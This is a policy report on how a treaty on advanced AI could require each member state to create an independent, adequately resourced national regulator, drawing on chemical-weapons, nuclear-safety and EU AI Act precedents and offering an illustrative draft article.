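# Requiring an independent and adequately resourced national AI regulator by treaty

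## What the clause would do and where the idea comes from

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence could require every member state to set up a national AI regulator. This would be a public body with legal power over AI firms, separate from the parts of government that promote AI, and with enough staff and money to do its work. Earlier treaties impose similar duties. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each member to have a nuclear regulator, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires each to name a National Authority. The idea is newer in AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, requires oversight mechanisms but not a regulator that licenses firms. Researchers and campaigners have drafted stricter agreements, which differ considerably in what they expect of national bodies.

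### How a treaty reaches a firm

Treaties bind states, so a treaty duty must reach a *frontier developer* (a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) through national law. A *party* (a state, or a regional body such as Euratom, that has joined the treaty) accepts the duty and passes an *implementing law*, a national statute that turns the treaty's terms into rules for people and firms. A *competent authority*, meaning any public body that the party names for the treaty's tasks, then applies that law. The term is broad enough to include a desk in a foreign ministry that forwards forms to an international secretariat. A *regulator* is a competent authority with legal power to set rules, license, inspect and enforce.

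Chemical weapons law shows how this works in practice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) explains that Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) obliges states to pass laws that forbid individuals and companies to make or use such weapons. The United States put the duty to name a national authority into statute. *Designation of United States National Authority*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the President to designate the Department of State. India's lawmakers justified their own law on the grounds that officials would have to collect data continuously, and to deadlines, from industrial units all over the country, according to the text on the legal database Indian Kanoon.

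When a firm breaks the rules, its state is in breach only if the state itself failed to act, by passing no law, not monitoring the firm, or doing nothing about a violation it found. The quality of the national regulator therefore matters most in a *host state*, one where a frontier developer or a very large AI computing site operates.

How much a party has promised depends on the verb in the clause. A duty of result obliges the state to bring something about, and good intentions do not excuse failure, while a duty of conduct obliges it to make a serious effort. *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion, sorts the duties in the Paris Agreement this way. Preparing and maintaining a national climate plan is a duty of result, but carrying it out is a duty of conduct, which the court measures by "due diligence". *The ICJ and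 the climate crisis*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that a state acts wrongfully under a duty of conduct if it does not use all the means at its disposal. The court called this standard stringent. It also held that the line between the two kinds of duty is not always sharp, and that under customary law a state's capabilities help determine how much diligence it owes.

A clause saying that a state "shall establish" a regulator would oblige the state to achieve that result, whereas "shall take appropriate steps to ensure independence" would oblige it only to make an effort. A state could meet the second obligation while its regulator still took instructions from the minister.

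### The two models

Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have national safety rules, a licensing system that bans unlicensed operation, inspection, and enforcement that includes revoking licences. Article 8 contains both kinds of promise. Its first paragraph imposes a duty of result by requiring a regulatory body "provided with adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Its second paragraph obliges parties only to take "appropriate steps" towards *effective separation*, which means keeping the regulator's functions apart from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This weaker duty is the closest the article comes to requiring independence, and the word "independent" does not appear in it. For AI, the equivalent of the nuclear body would be a *promotional body*, meaning a ministry, agency, fund or state company whose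 task is to develop, sell, finance or use AI. The preamble describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention". Parties report on what they have done and discuss one another's reports at meetings no more than three years apart. This is *peer review*, an examination by other parties or their experts, usually without penalties. An *audit*, as in civil aviation, is stricter because an international body examines the state against fixed questions and issues a score or a finding.

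The CWC's requirement for a National Authority is much looser. The Authority must serve as the "national focal point for effective liaison" with the OPCW and the other parties, but each state decides its size, structure, composition and mandate. In a country with little chemical industry, one or two people inside an existing ministry are enough. A country with a large industry may set up a separate agency, but it doesn't have to. This is partly because the CWC has international inspectors who visit declared plants. The nuclear convention has none, so national regulators do nearly all the checking of reactors under it. Similarly, the less an international body inspects under an AI treaty, the more the treaty has to demand of national regulators.

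### What a national AI regulator would do

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes a scheme centred on licensing. A firm would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations in a training run). Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ such operations per second would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability.

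A licence is of little use unless someone can assess the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that public bodies test models during development as well as before release, with access to their inner workings. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in the paper, does not think that current evaluations can certify a system as safe. The regulator would therefore have to make judgements, which is one reason it matters who can put pressure on it.

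A blueprint for United States law by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, gives the fullest list of the remaining tasks. The government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle, examine developers itself, and accredit and supervise private verifiers. It would also receive confidential filings, publish an annual report in aggregate form, impose penalties, and issue emergency orders subject to prompt court review.

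A treaty would make the regulator answer to an international body, which a purely domestic regulator does not have to do. The most detailed account of what this could involve is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each party to report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins, along with the code and the data. Each party would also keep a register of all chip clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) and update it at least every 90 days. If another party raised a concern, the state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. A suspected site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call for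 a challenge inspection. One or two officials in a ministry could forward the reports, but they could not tell whether they were true.

### What the recent proposals ask of national bodies

All the proposals need capable national bodies. They are much vaguer about what would make those bodies independent or pay for them.

ControlAI uses the word "independent" most freely. It wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes, the public testing bodies that several states founded from 2023 on, into "independent national AI regulators". In the international version of its brief, ControlAI details the regulator's powers, including a Safety Board that can order a shutdown, but does not specify who appoints or dismisses the board, how many staff the regulator needs, or where its money comes from. For the United States, it proposes an agency outside the Department of Commerce, led by several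 commissioners with staggered terms. The President would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Fees from the regulated firms could fund the agency. Protections like these, which a legislature can write into law, are known as *formal independence*. In a footnote, however, ControlAI accepts that Congress might leave the institute inside Commerce. For Britain, it places the "independent" regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the government's AI growth programme, and adds nothing on funding. ControlAI thus applies the word to both a bipartisan commission and a body under a ministry, and a treaty that left "independent" undefined would allow every party to use it just as loosely.

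None of this is treaty language yet. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that countries adopt these measures at home before building towards a treaty. The group's founder argued for the treaty itself in June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). He wrote that member countries would ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on their soil, but he did not mention a national regulator.

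The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues gives safety institutes more authority than most regulators have. The institutes would set and revise the computing threshold above which the treaty applies, and decide how to calculate it. They would also approve the timing of tests, and a developer would have to convince them that its model posed no unacceptable risk. The paper is less clear about who would stop the training. In the abstract, the network of institutes has authority to pause development. In the detailed provisions, the institutes make the finding, but states must "ensure" the pause and bear final responsibility for enforcement, so a government would have to carry out even findings it disliked.

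The provisions assume the institutes will exist, but none obliges a state to create one, protect its staff from instructions, or give it a budget. The paper discusses conflicts of interest only for developers who test their own products. The omission is serious because Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply the treaty to public and military models as well as private ones, and an institute inside a government would then have to fail that government's own project. Several of these institutes also work today through access that developers grant voluntarily. China, which the paper treats as an essential party, had no official national institute when the paper was published.

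The MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues republished in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, comes nearest to a clause of this kind. Under Article IX, each party "creates or empowers a domestic agency" that maintains relationships with researchers working near the forbidden areas, penalises those who do forbidden research, and runs a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Parties must amend their statutes where the penalties require it. Article IX sets no conditions on the agency's independence, staffing or funding. The budget provision, in Article III, covers only the coalition's own organs, which the members of its Executive Council fund, at first the United States and China. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the fifteen articles mentions a domestic agency only under Article IX, although parties would also need some national body to count chips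 and report training runs.

The draft's agency would have to stay on good terms with researchers and also punish them, which gives it a reason to overlook violations. Scher and colleagues cite the US Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration as models for the agency. Both are responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, so neither is separate from the use of the technology it polices.

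The gap exists because Scher and colleagues assume that the parties do not trust one another, and so rely on outsiders. A training run above the 10²² threshold could not start without written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and both countries might place auditors inside high-risk organisations. A pliant national agency can hide less when foreign inspectors are present. This approach works well for large training runs, but less well for the ban on research, because banned research may involve only a few people and ordinary hardware, and the domestic agency would do much of the daily work. It also fails for any treaty that the great powers sign without accepting each other's inspectors.

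### The case for the clause, and the case against

The main argument for the clause is that a rule has no effect without a capable enforcer. A state can ban dangerous training runs by law and have nobody able to recognise one. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues cite, found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that they have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. This supports the argument only indirectly, since a national regulator is different from a penalty between states.

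Weak enforcement in one country is also a problem for others. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one jurisdiction that employs someone in a second, who operates chips in a third. Each state can claim that another is responsible, and the work will tend to move to where no regulator checks. It is hard to say to what extent frontier developers would relocate. Their largest data centres, as Miotti notes, draw as much power as small cities, and a firm cannot move one quickly. Remote access makes relocation easier, because staff can stay where they are while only the computing goes abroad.

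The first objection to the clause is its cost. Specialists who can test frontier models are scarce and expensive, and a *low-capacity state*, one without the money, staff or expertise to run a technical AI regulator alone, might have no frontier developer to regulate. Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes as a remedy. Some in the industry would give much of the work to a different kind of body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July 2026, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. It would be modelled on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

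Governments also dislike treaties that specify how they must organize their own ministries. Treaties normally leave them the kind of freedom that CWC members have over their National Authorities, and a clause that fixes terms of office and sources of funding departs from that practice. Such a clause could discourage the United States and China from joining, and both the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the MIRI draft depend on their participation. An AI treaty without either country would leave most frontier development untouched, however good its regulator clause.

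The most serious objection for a drafter is that a state could comply only on paper. It could found an agency, give its head a fixed term, and ban anyone from giving the head instructions, but then appoint a loyalist and leave half the posts vacant. The agency would have formal independence but little *actual independence*, which is how far a regulator decides without pressure in practice. Stricter wording alone does not solve this, and may make it worse by rewarding states that are good at drafting statutes.

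On balance, the case for the clause is strong for states that host an advanced AI industry and weak for those that don't, which supports a duty that grows with how much a state has to supervise. The objections about cost and sovereignty are reasons to scale the duty and to give states some choice over the regulator's form. Because states could comply only on paper, the clause needs requirements that outsiders can check, such as whether the regulator has received its funding, filled its posts and made decisions the government opposed. Each later section before the conclusion ends with one paragraph of an illustrative draft article, written for this report rather than taken from an existing treaty.

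## Deciding what kind of body the treaty requires

A drafter first has to decide whether the treaty requires a contact office or a regulator with its own powers. Both count as competent authorities, and many treaties are worded loosely enough to allow either. If the international body asks a state about a suspicious training run, a contact office can only forward the question to the firm, while a regulator can demand an answer, check it on site and stop the run.

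### The least a state can do under existing rules

Paragraph 4 of the CWC's Article VII requires each state to have a National Authority, but a state complies as soon as it gives some office the job of liaison. The paragraph does not mention any power to license, inspect or punish. The duty to ban chemical weapons in national law is in a different paragraph of the same article, so a state can comply with paragraph 4 even if its National Authority has no law to apply.

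Article 26 of the AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius sounds stricter, but it does not require a dedicated authority. Each party must "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. These must work independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources, but the article does not list the powers. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each party may extend the tasks of bodies it already has. According to the report, the independence required is "functional" and can exist even in an oversight unit inside a government body. A state could therefore comply by adding AI to the duties of its data protection authority and its ombudsman, without giving either one the power to license anything.

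The convention's scope reduces the task further. Article 3 covers AI used by public authorities and their contractors, but each party may choose whether to apply the convention's principles to other private firms or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The convention also leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A frontier developer's training run would therefore usually fall outside the convention until the model is released.

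Earlier drafts seem to have required more. A June 2022 draft by the Council of Europe (2022) had an article headed "National supervisory authorities", and Chambers' legal commentary *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes an early version that required signatories to set up such authorities. The looser phrase about "mechanisms" was already in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023). The change fits a wider pattern in the negotiations. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) reports that the European Commission and many EU governments cared more about the number of signatories than about an ambitious text. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, pressed for flexibility, especially over private firms. Civil society groups asked for independent oversight but had little influence.

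So far the flexible wording has not produced many members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, but only one ratification, the European Union's, announced on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. This weakens the argument that a drafter must keep the regulator clause vague to attract members, though it doesn't prove that a stricter Article 26 would have done as well, because ratification depends on much besides the wording of one article.

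The EU AI Act goes a step further, because EU law attaches powers to the bodies that states must name. Each member state must have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 70*, current text). A notifying authority approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess high-risk AI systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Under paragraph 2 of Article 70, the state must tell the Commission which bodies it has chosen and make one market surveillance authority its single point of contact. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026, but within Article 70 it changed only paragraph 8, which deals with guidance for smaller firms.

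Article 70 of the EU AI Act lets a state use one body or many, new or old, as long as they act independently and without bias, and it also sets rules on staff and resources. States have interpreted the independence condition loosely. Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how EU states apply the Act. The article has limited relevance to frontier developers because the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise AI systems, such as hiring software or medical devices. It is mainly useful as a test of how states respond when a binding text requires them to name a body with powers.

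A contact office would not satisfy the International Atomic Energy Agency's Convention on Nuclear Safety either. Article 8 makes the regulatory body responsible for the rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement that Article 7 requires. Article 2 defines that body by its powers, as "any body or bodies" with legal authority to grant licences and regulate nuclear plants. An office that cannot refuse a licence is therefore not a regulatory body under the convention. A state can still write lenient rules. Because the convention specifies much less about who holds the powers, a state can also divide the work among several agencies or let a minister sign the licences, in which case the minister appears to count as part of the regulatory body.

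### Naming a body is easier than giving it powers

The CWC has the longest record on this point. By 31 July 2025, all of its 193 parties except Somalia had a National Authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 parties had laws covering all of what the OPCW calls the initial measures. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had reported no law. The figures rely largely on states' own reports, so the true position may be worse.

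The initial measures are modest. They are the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants to declare:

- legal definitions of the main terms
- controls on listed chemicals, and reporting of trade in them
- prohibitions
- penalties
- application of the criminal law to nationals abroad
- a legal basis for issuing regulations
- the National Authority itself

Nearly every state has managed the last item, which an executive order can often deal with. The others usually need a legislature.

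Progress on them has been slow, even though the OPCW offers help with drafting. In 2013, when the parties adopted these criteria, 107 states had full laws and 47 had none. The number with full laws rose by 23 over the next twelve years, and by two in the last year. At the average pace since 2013, the remaining 63 states would finish in the late 2050s. Of the 27 states still without a law, 25 had told the OPCW they were drafting one, but some drafts have been stuck for years, and only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update.

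A National Authority can have real powers if its own state provides them. The UK's is a unit in the energy ministry, which the CWC permits. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires firms and universities to supply information on request and admit OPCW inspectors, and it requires a licence to make, hold or use the most toxic chemicals. The unit deals with about 350 organisations a year, and 11 of them received such licences in 2025. It does much of a regulator's work, but its powers come from an Act of Parliament, and the UK would have satisfied the treaty's clause on National Authorities without them. The information requests also go out in the name of the Secretary of State, so the powers belong partly to a politician.

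EU member states have also been slow to designate authorities under the AI Act, so the CWC's record may not be fully explained by poor countries with little chemical industry and little reason to hurry. The EU's 27 members are mostly rich, have experienced regulators, and answer to a Commission that can take them to court. They had a year from the Act's entry into force, until 2 August 2025, to designate their authorities. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact had entries for eight of the 27. The Future of Life Institute instead counted the states that had designated both kinds of authority. As of 17 June 2026, nine had done so, twelve had a bill pending, had made an announcement or had designated one authority, and six had designated none.

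The Act also required the same 27 states to list the existing public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, which may request documents about high-risk AI systems within the limits of their mandates. By June 2026 all 27 had made the list, and Austria and Germany had each named about twenty bodies. The list was due nine months before states had to designate their market surveillance authorities, which partly explains why more states had completed it. But the states that were late in designating those authorities were mostly waiting for legislation. Germany's cabinet had adopted a bill in February 2026 that still had to pass both chambers, and France, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands also had only draft laws.

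A treaty clause that requires states only to name a body would probably achieve near-universal compliance and change little. If the clause also requires them to give that body powers, members should expect many states to comply late, and the drafter has to plan for that.

### New or existing, one or several

States can put existing bodies to work faster than new ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's list, none of the nine states that had finished by June 2026 had created an authority for the purpose. They used telecoms regulators, a cybersecurity agency, digital government agencies and ministers. Poland chose to create a Commission on Development and Safety of AI, and its bill had passed only the lower house by then. A new body need not be slow if the state starts early. Spain founded its AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act was law, although it had still not settled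 on a notifying authority three years later.

The argument for creating a new body is that an existing one brings its old priorities. A telecoms regulator's staff understand spectrum and network pricing, and AI may remain a side task for them for years. Its statute may also lack the powers the treaty requires. A new body can have a statute written for the purpose, but it starts with no staff, reputation or allies in government, when the firms it supervises are moving fastest. A treaty has little reason to make this choice for every state. The phrase "establish or designate", which appears in all four texts, is good enough if the clause specifies the regulator's powers, because a state that designates an existing body must then amend that body's statute to add any powers it lacks.

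The number of bodies matters more. Cyprus gave every role under Article 70 to one official, its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland designated fifteen existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and two of its four notifying authorities are ministers. Both countries were among the nine that had finished designating authorities, so neither model is obviously quicker to set up.

Having several authorities makes sense when AI is part of a product that an existing agency regulates. A medicines agency already knows how hospitals buy and use software, and it has inspectors and legal powers there. Finland's list therefore includes its Medicines Agency and its Energy Authority. However, several authorities are harder to coordinate. Ireland planned to add a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate its fifteen authorities and replace the minister as single point of contact, so even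 the dispersed model needed a central body. The same problem occurs in chemical weapons law, where ministries may pass relevant rules without telling the National Authority. Several states have told the OPCW that they lack a full picture of their own legislation.

The argument for a single authority is much stronger for frontier models. A regulator needs clear authority to order a halt to a training run, but nobody knows during training whether the model will end up in hospitals, banks or power grids, so no sectoral body has a clear claim to supervise the run. Fifteen sectoral regulators would also compete for the same few specialists, and a firm under pressure from one could ask another to interpret the rules more leniently.

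Concentrating authority in one regulator also makes supervision easier to weaken, because a government needs to influence only one appointment. That is a reason to protect the regulator well, and sectoral bodies can still supervise particular uses of AI. The treaty should therefore require each state to give one regulator the power to license and stop frontier training, and let the state decide how to arrange everything else.

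### Setting a deadline that states will feel

Most states missed the AI Act's deadline, even though it was clear. Nearly two years after the Act entered into force, a third of them had finished. A longer period would give legislatures more time, but frontier AI changes a lot in two years, and the CWC record gives little reason to think states use extra time well.

Setting two deadlines instead of one would be an improvement. Naming a contact point takes weeks, so the treaty can require it within three months, which gives the international body somebody to talk to. Eighteen months is a reasonable period for passing the statute that creates or empowers the regulator, though any figure is a judgement. EU states had twelve months to make their designations, and some legislatures would still struggle with eighteen.

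The ban on unlicensed operation in Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety is a more powerful device. If only the regulator can issue licences, a state without a regulator has no lawful reactors. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to training runs. After the deadline, a host state whose regulator lacks the required powers would have to block new frontier training. Delay would then hurt the state's own AI industry, giving firms that normally lobby against regulators a reason to want this one in place. But a state that fails to legislate will not have enacted the ban either. The treaty should therefore place the duty directly on the state, so that allowing an unlicensed run is itself a breach and other parties do not have to argue about whether the state was making a serious effort.

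The treaty could also make having the regulator a condition of joining. The Council of Europe convention has a mild version of this condition, requiring each party to declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will deal with private firms. A strict version would keep out states that have only promised to create a regulator, but it could also delay entry into force for years, and the treaty would bind no state in the meantime. If the treaty must restrain the leading AI countries soon, the ban on unlicensed training looks like the better tool.

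### The minimum powers

Article 26 of the Council of Europe convention uses the phrase "necessary powers", which lets each state judge its own compliance. With a list of specific requirements, outsiders can check a statute line by line. The CWC's parties reached this conclusion late, but an AI treaty can include a list from the start. The CWC entered into force in 1997, and its parties agreed on the present criteria in 2013 because they considered the previous ones obsolete and ineffective.

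Lists have two weaknesses. First, legal systems differ, and in some of them only a court can impose a fine. The list should describe what the regulator must be able to bring about, such as a penalty for a violation, and accept different routes to it. Second, lists go out of date. Parties to the CWC added chemicals to its most tightly controlled category in 2019, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. Five years later, it was part of national law in 82 of 193 states. Twelve were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. Computing thresholds for AI will need revision far more often than lists of nerve agents. Some states avoided the delay because their laws refer directly to the CWC's annex, so changes to the annex apply at home without a new vote. An AI treaty should call for this approach where a constitution allows it. Elsewhere, the regulator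 needs power to update the thresholds by regulation.

Nuclear law can supply the core of the list: rules, licences, inspection and enforcement. But a reactor stands in one place for decades, while a training run may last a few months and use rented chips, so the regulator must be able to get records from cloud providers and data centres as well as the developer. It must also be able to test a model during training and order an immediate halt, because revoking a licence after the run achieves little. If the treaty has its own inspectors, somebody must have the legal right to let them in. By July 2025, 118 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported full legal provisions for inspectors' access and 12 had reported partial ones. Some of the others have no plants to inspect, but a host state under an AI treaty would always have something to inspect.

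These powers would be excessive for a state with no frontier developer and no very large computing site. A contact office and a law against unlicensed training are enough there at first. But a firm might choose such a state because nobody there can supervise it, so the clause should require a regulator to be in place before the first large site begins work.

An illustrative first paragraph, on establishment and powers, could read:

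> 1\. (a) Each Party shall designate a competent authority as its point of contact within three months after this Agreement enters into force for it.
>
> (b) Each Party shall, within eighteen months after that entry into force, prohibit by law any training of AI models above the thresholds in the Annex without a licence from a regulator.
>
> (c) Within the same eighteen months, each host State shall establish or designate by law a single regulator for such training. The law shall give the regulator itself the power to:
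>
> (i) issue binding rules and update them when the Annex changes;
>
> (ii) obtain information and records from developers and from providers of computing;
>
> (iii) grant, refuse, limit, suspend and revoke licences;
>
> (iv) enter and inspect sites, test models during and after training, and secure the same access for inspectors under this Agreement;
>
> (v) order an immediate halt to training;
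>
> (vi) impose penalties, or bring violations before a court that can impose them; and
>
> (vii) exchange information with the Secretariat and with other Parties' regulators.
>
> (d) A host State may assign the supervision of particular uses of AI to other bodies. The regulator shall remain responsible for the powers in subparagraph (c).
>
> (e) After the period in subparagraph (c), a host State shall not allow new training above the thresholds to begin until its regulator holds all the powers in that subparagraph. A Party that expects to become a host State shall comply with subparagraph (c) before the developer or computing site concerned begins operating.

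## Separating the regulator from bodies that promote or use AI

A state can give its regulator every power listed in the first paragraph and still place it under the minister responsible for growing the AI industry. Drafters who want to prevent this usually start from Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a single sentence that requires less than many people assume.

### What Article 8(2) requires

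The International Atomic Energy Agency's convention requires a state to take "appropriate steps" to ensure "effective separation" between the "functions" of its nuclear regulator and those of bodies concerned with the "promotion or utilization" of nuclear power.

National regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the text of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) at expert meetings from 1992 to 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They took most of its duties from safety principles that the agency had published in 1993, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). The preamble describes the convention as a commitment to principles rather than to detailed standards.

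"Appropriate steps" makes this a duty of conduct. The phrase appears in every article from 10 to 19, on matters from the siting of plants to emergency plans, so it was not a special concession on independence. Even so, another party has to argue that the steps a state took were not appropriate, and cannot simply point to a missing separation.

However, the word "effective" covers practice as well as law, so a statute that divides the tasks is not enough if the same people carry out both. But the convention does not define the word or give anyone the power to rule on it. The IAEA advises that the regulator should prepare the national report, so the body whose separation is in doubt describes that separation, and the parties debate the report in confidence.

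The most important word is "functions", because the article does not mention a separate organisation, ministry or minister. It assumes that the promoter is some "other body", but Article 2 defines the regulatory body only by its powers. A safety division and an industry division under the same minister could therefore count as the regulatory body and the other body. Only a single body with both jobs would clearly fail the requirement.

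"Promotion or utilization" covers users as well as advocates, so it includes a state electricity company, and "organization" is broad enough to include private operators. The convention applies only to land-based civil power plants, but this sentence refers to nuclear energy in general, so a weapons ministry that licensed civil reactors would probably violate it too.

Later nuclear rules fill some of the gaps. The preamble recommends consulting international safety guidelines, and the main one today is GSR Part 1, the IAEA's general requirements for governments and regulators. It calls for a regulator that is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from anyone whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence them. If a government department runs a plant, the regulator must be separate from that department. GSR Part 1 also accepts that no regulator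 will be entirely separate from the rest of government. INSAG-17, a 2003 report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers, is mostly about how regulators reach decisions (on technical grounds, openly and without outside pressure) and much less about where they sit within government.

Neither document binds states in general. Euratom Directive 2014/87, which the European Union adopted after the Fukushima accident, binds EU member states and is stricter. Member states "shall ensure" the regulator's independence from undue influence, which is a duty of result. The regulator may not seek or take instructions from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and the directive also sets conditions on budget, staff and conflicts of interest. However, it requires only functional separation, so a treaty that copied this directive, the strictest of these texts, would include a useful ban on instructions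 but no duty to create a separate organisation.

### The United States before 1974

The United States' experience with nuclear regulation provides some evidence on whether functional separation is enough. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and regulating it. In 1961 the commission divided the two jobs internally by giving its regulatory staff their own director, who reported to the commissioners instead of to the general manager in charge of the promotional programmes.

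Both chains of command still led to the same commissioners. The regulatory staff also depended on the reactor development division for much of their safety research, and that division's priority was a new type of reactor. By 1972, when the commission held public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of its own experts openly doubted that the systems would work as promised.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over all licensing and related regulatory work, including inspection, enforcement and safety standards. Promotion and technology development went to a research agency that Congress merged into the Department of Energy three years later. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the United States tells the other parties that this division completely separated regulation from promotion.

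The 1974 law separated regulation from promotion for commercial reactors. But with limited exceptions, according to the NRC, the Department of Energy, which makes nuclear weapons, still regulates its own nuclear activities, including the disposal of its own low-level waste. An AI treaty that ignored military and state laboratories would leave the same gap.

Congress removed a conflict of interest by splitting the agency, but this did not make the new regulator competent either. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, when the NRC was regulating nuclear plants.

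### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan is a harder case for Article 8(2), because it had a distinct regulator and had been a party to the convention from the start. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry during their careers. A separate commission in the Cabinet Office reviewed the agency's work but did not license plants. In 2007 an IAEA review team judged the agency effectively independent of the ministry's energy branch and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

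Four years later a tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, TEPCO. It called the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power and the operators "a mockery". It found that the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power there. The agency also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave the company no specific instructions to do so.

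The Diet had passed a reform two weeks before the report appeared. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September as a five-member commission under the environment ministry and took over the work of both earlier bodies. The law also restricted its officials from returning to the offices that promote nuclear power. Without this rule, an inspector at a separate agency could still expect the industry ministry to decide on his next promotion, and so have a reason to please it even if nobody there gave him an order.

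Two failures do not show how often shared arrangements fail, and several countries kept nuclear safety inside a ministry for years without a serious accident. The Diet commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise, which moving them to another ministry does not fix. Still, the Japanese case is strong evidence on the narrower question of how to word the treaty requirement. Japan could report a separation of functions at successive review meetings, and it changed the arrangement only after an accident.

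### Which bodies promote AI

The bodies that promote AI are spread across government, whereas those that promote nuclear energy are few and easy to name. Economy and trade ministries are the most obvious AI promoters. The US Commerce Department, for example, promotes American exports generally, and a presidential order of July 2025 gave it a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI technology.

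Public investors are a newer kind of promoter. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI and xAI. If a regulator halts a training run at a firm that the state partly owns, the state loses money. State laboratories that train their own models would apply to the regulator for licences. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want the most capable models early, and a regulator that delays a model's release may also delay a weapon that uses it.

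Copying the nuclear wording on "utilization" would disqualify too many bodies, because almost all ministries use AI, whereas few use nuclear energy. A tax office with a chatbot could not host the regulator, and the regulator could not use AI to examine models. The treaty needs a narrower definition. A sensible one covers bodies that train frontier models, own or finance the firms that do, have the task of expanding the industry, or rely on frontier models for military or intelligence work. It can leave out ordinary customers, such as a health service that buys diagnostic software.

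### Where governments are putting AI regulators

Most current plans put the regulator close to a body that promotes AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent verification organisations to examine models.

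The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the department far more to decide. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and officials could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Placement in the department also matters most under this draft, because the cabinet member who could slow a frontier developer would also have to help sell American AI abroad.

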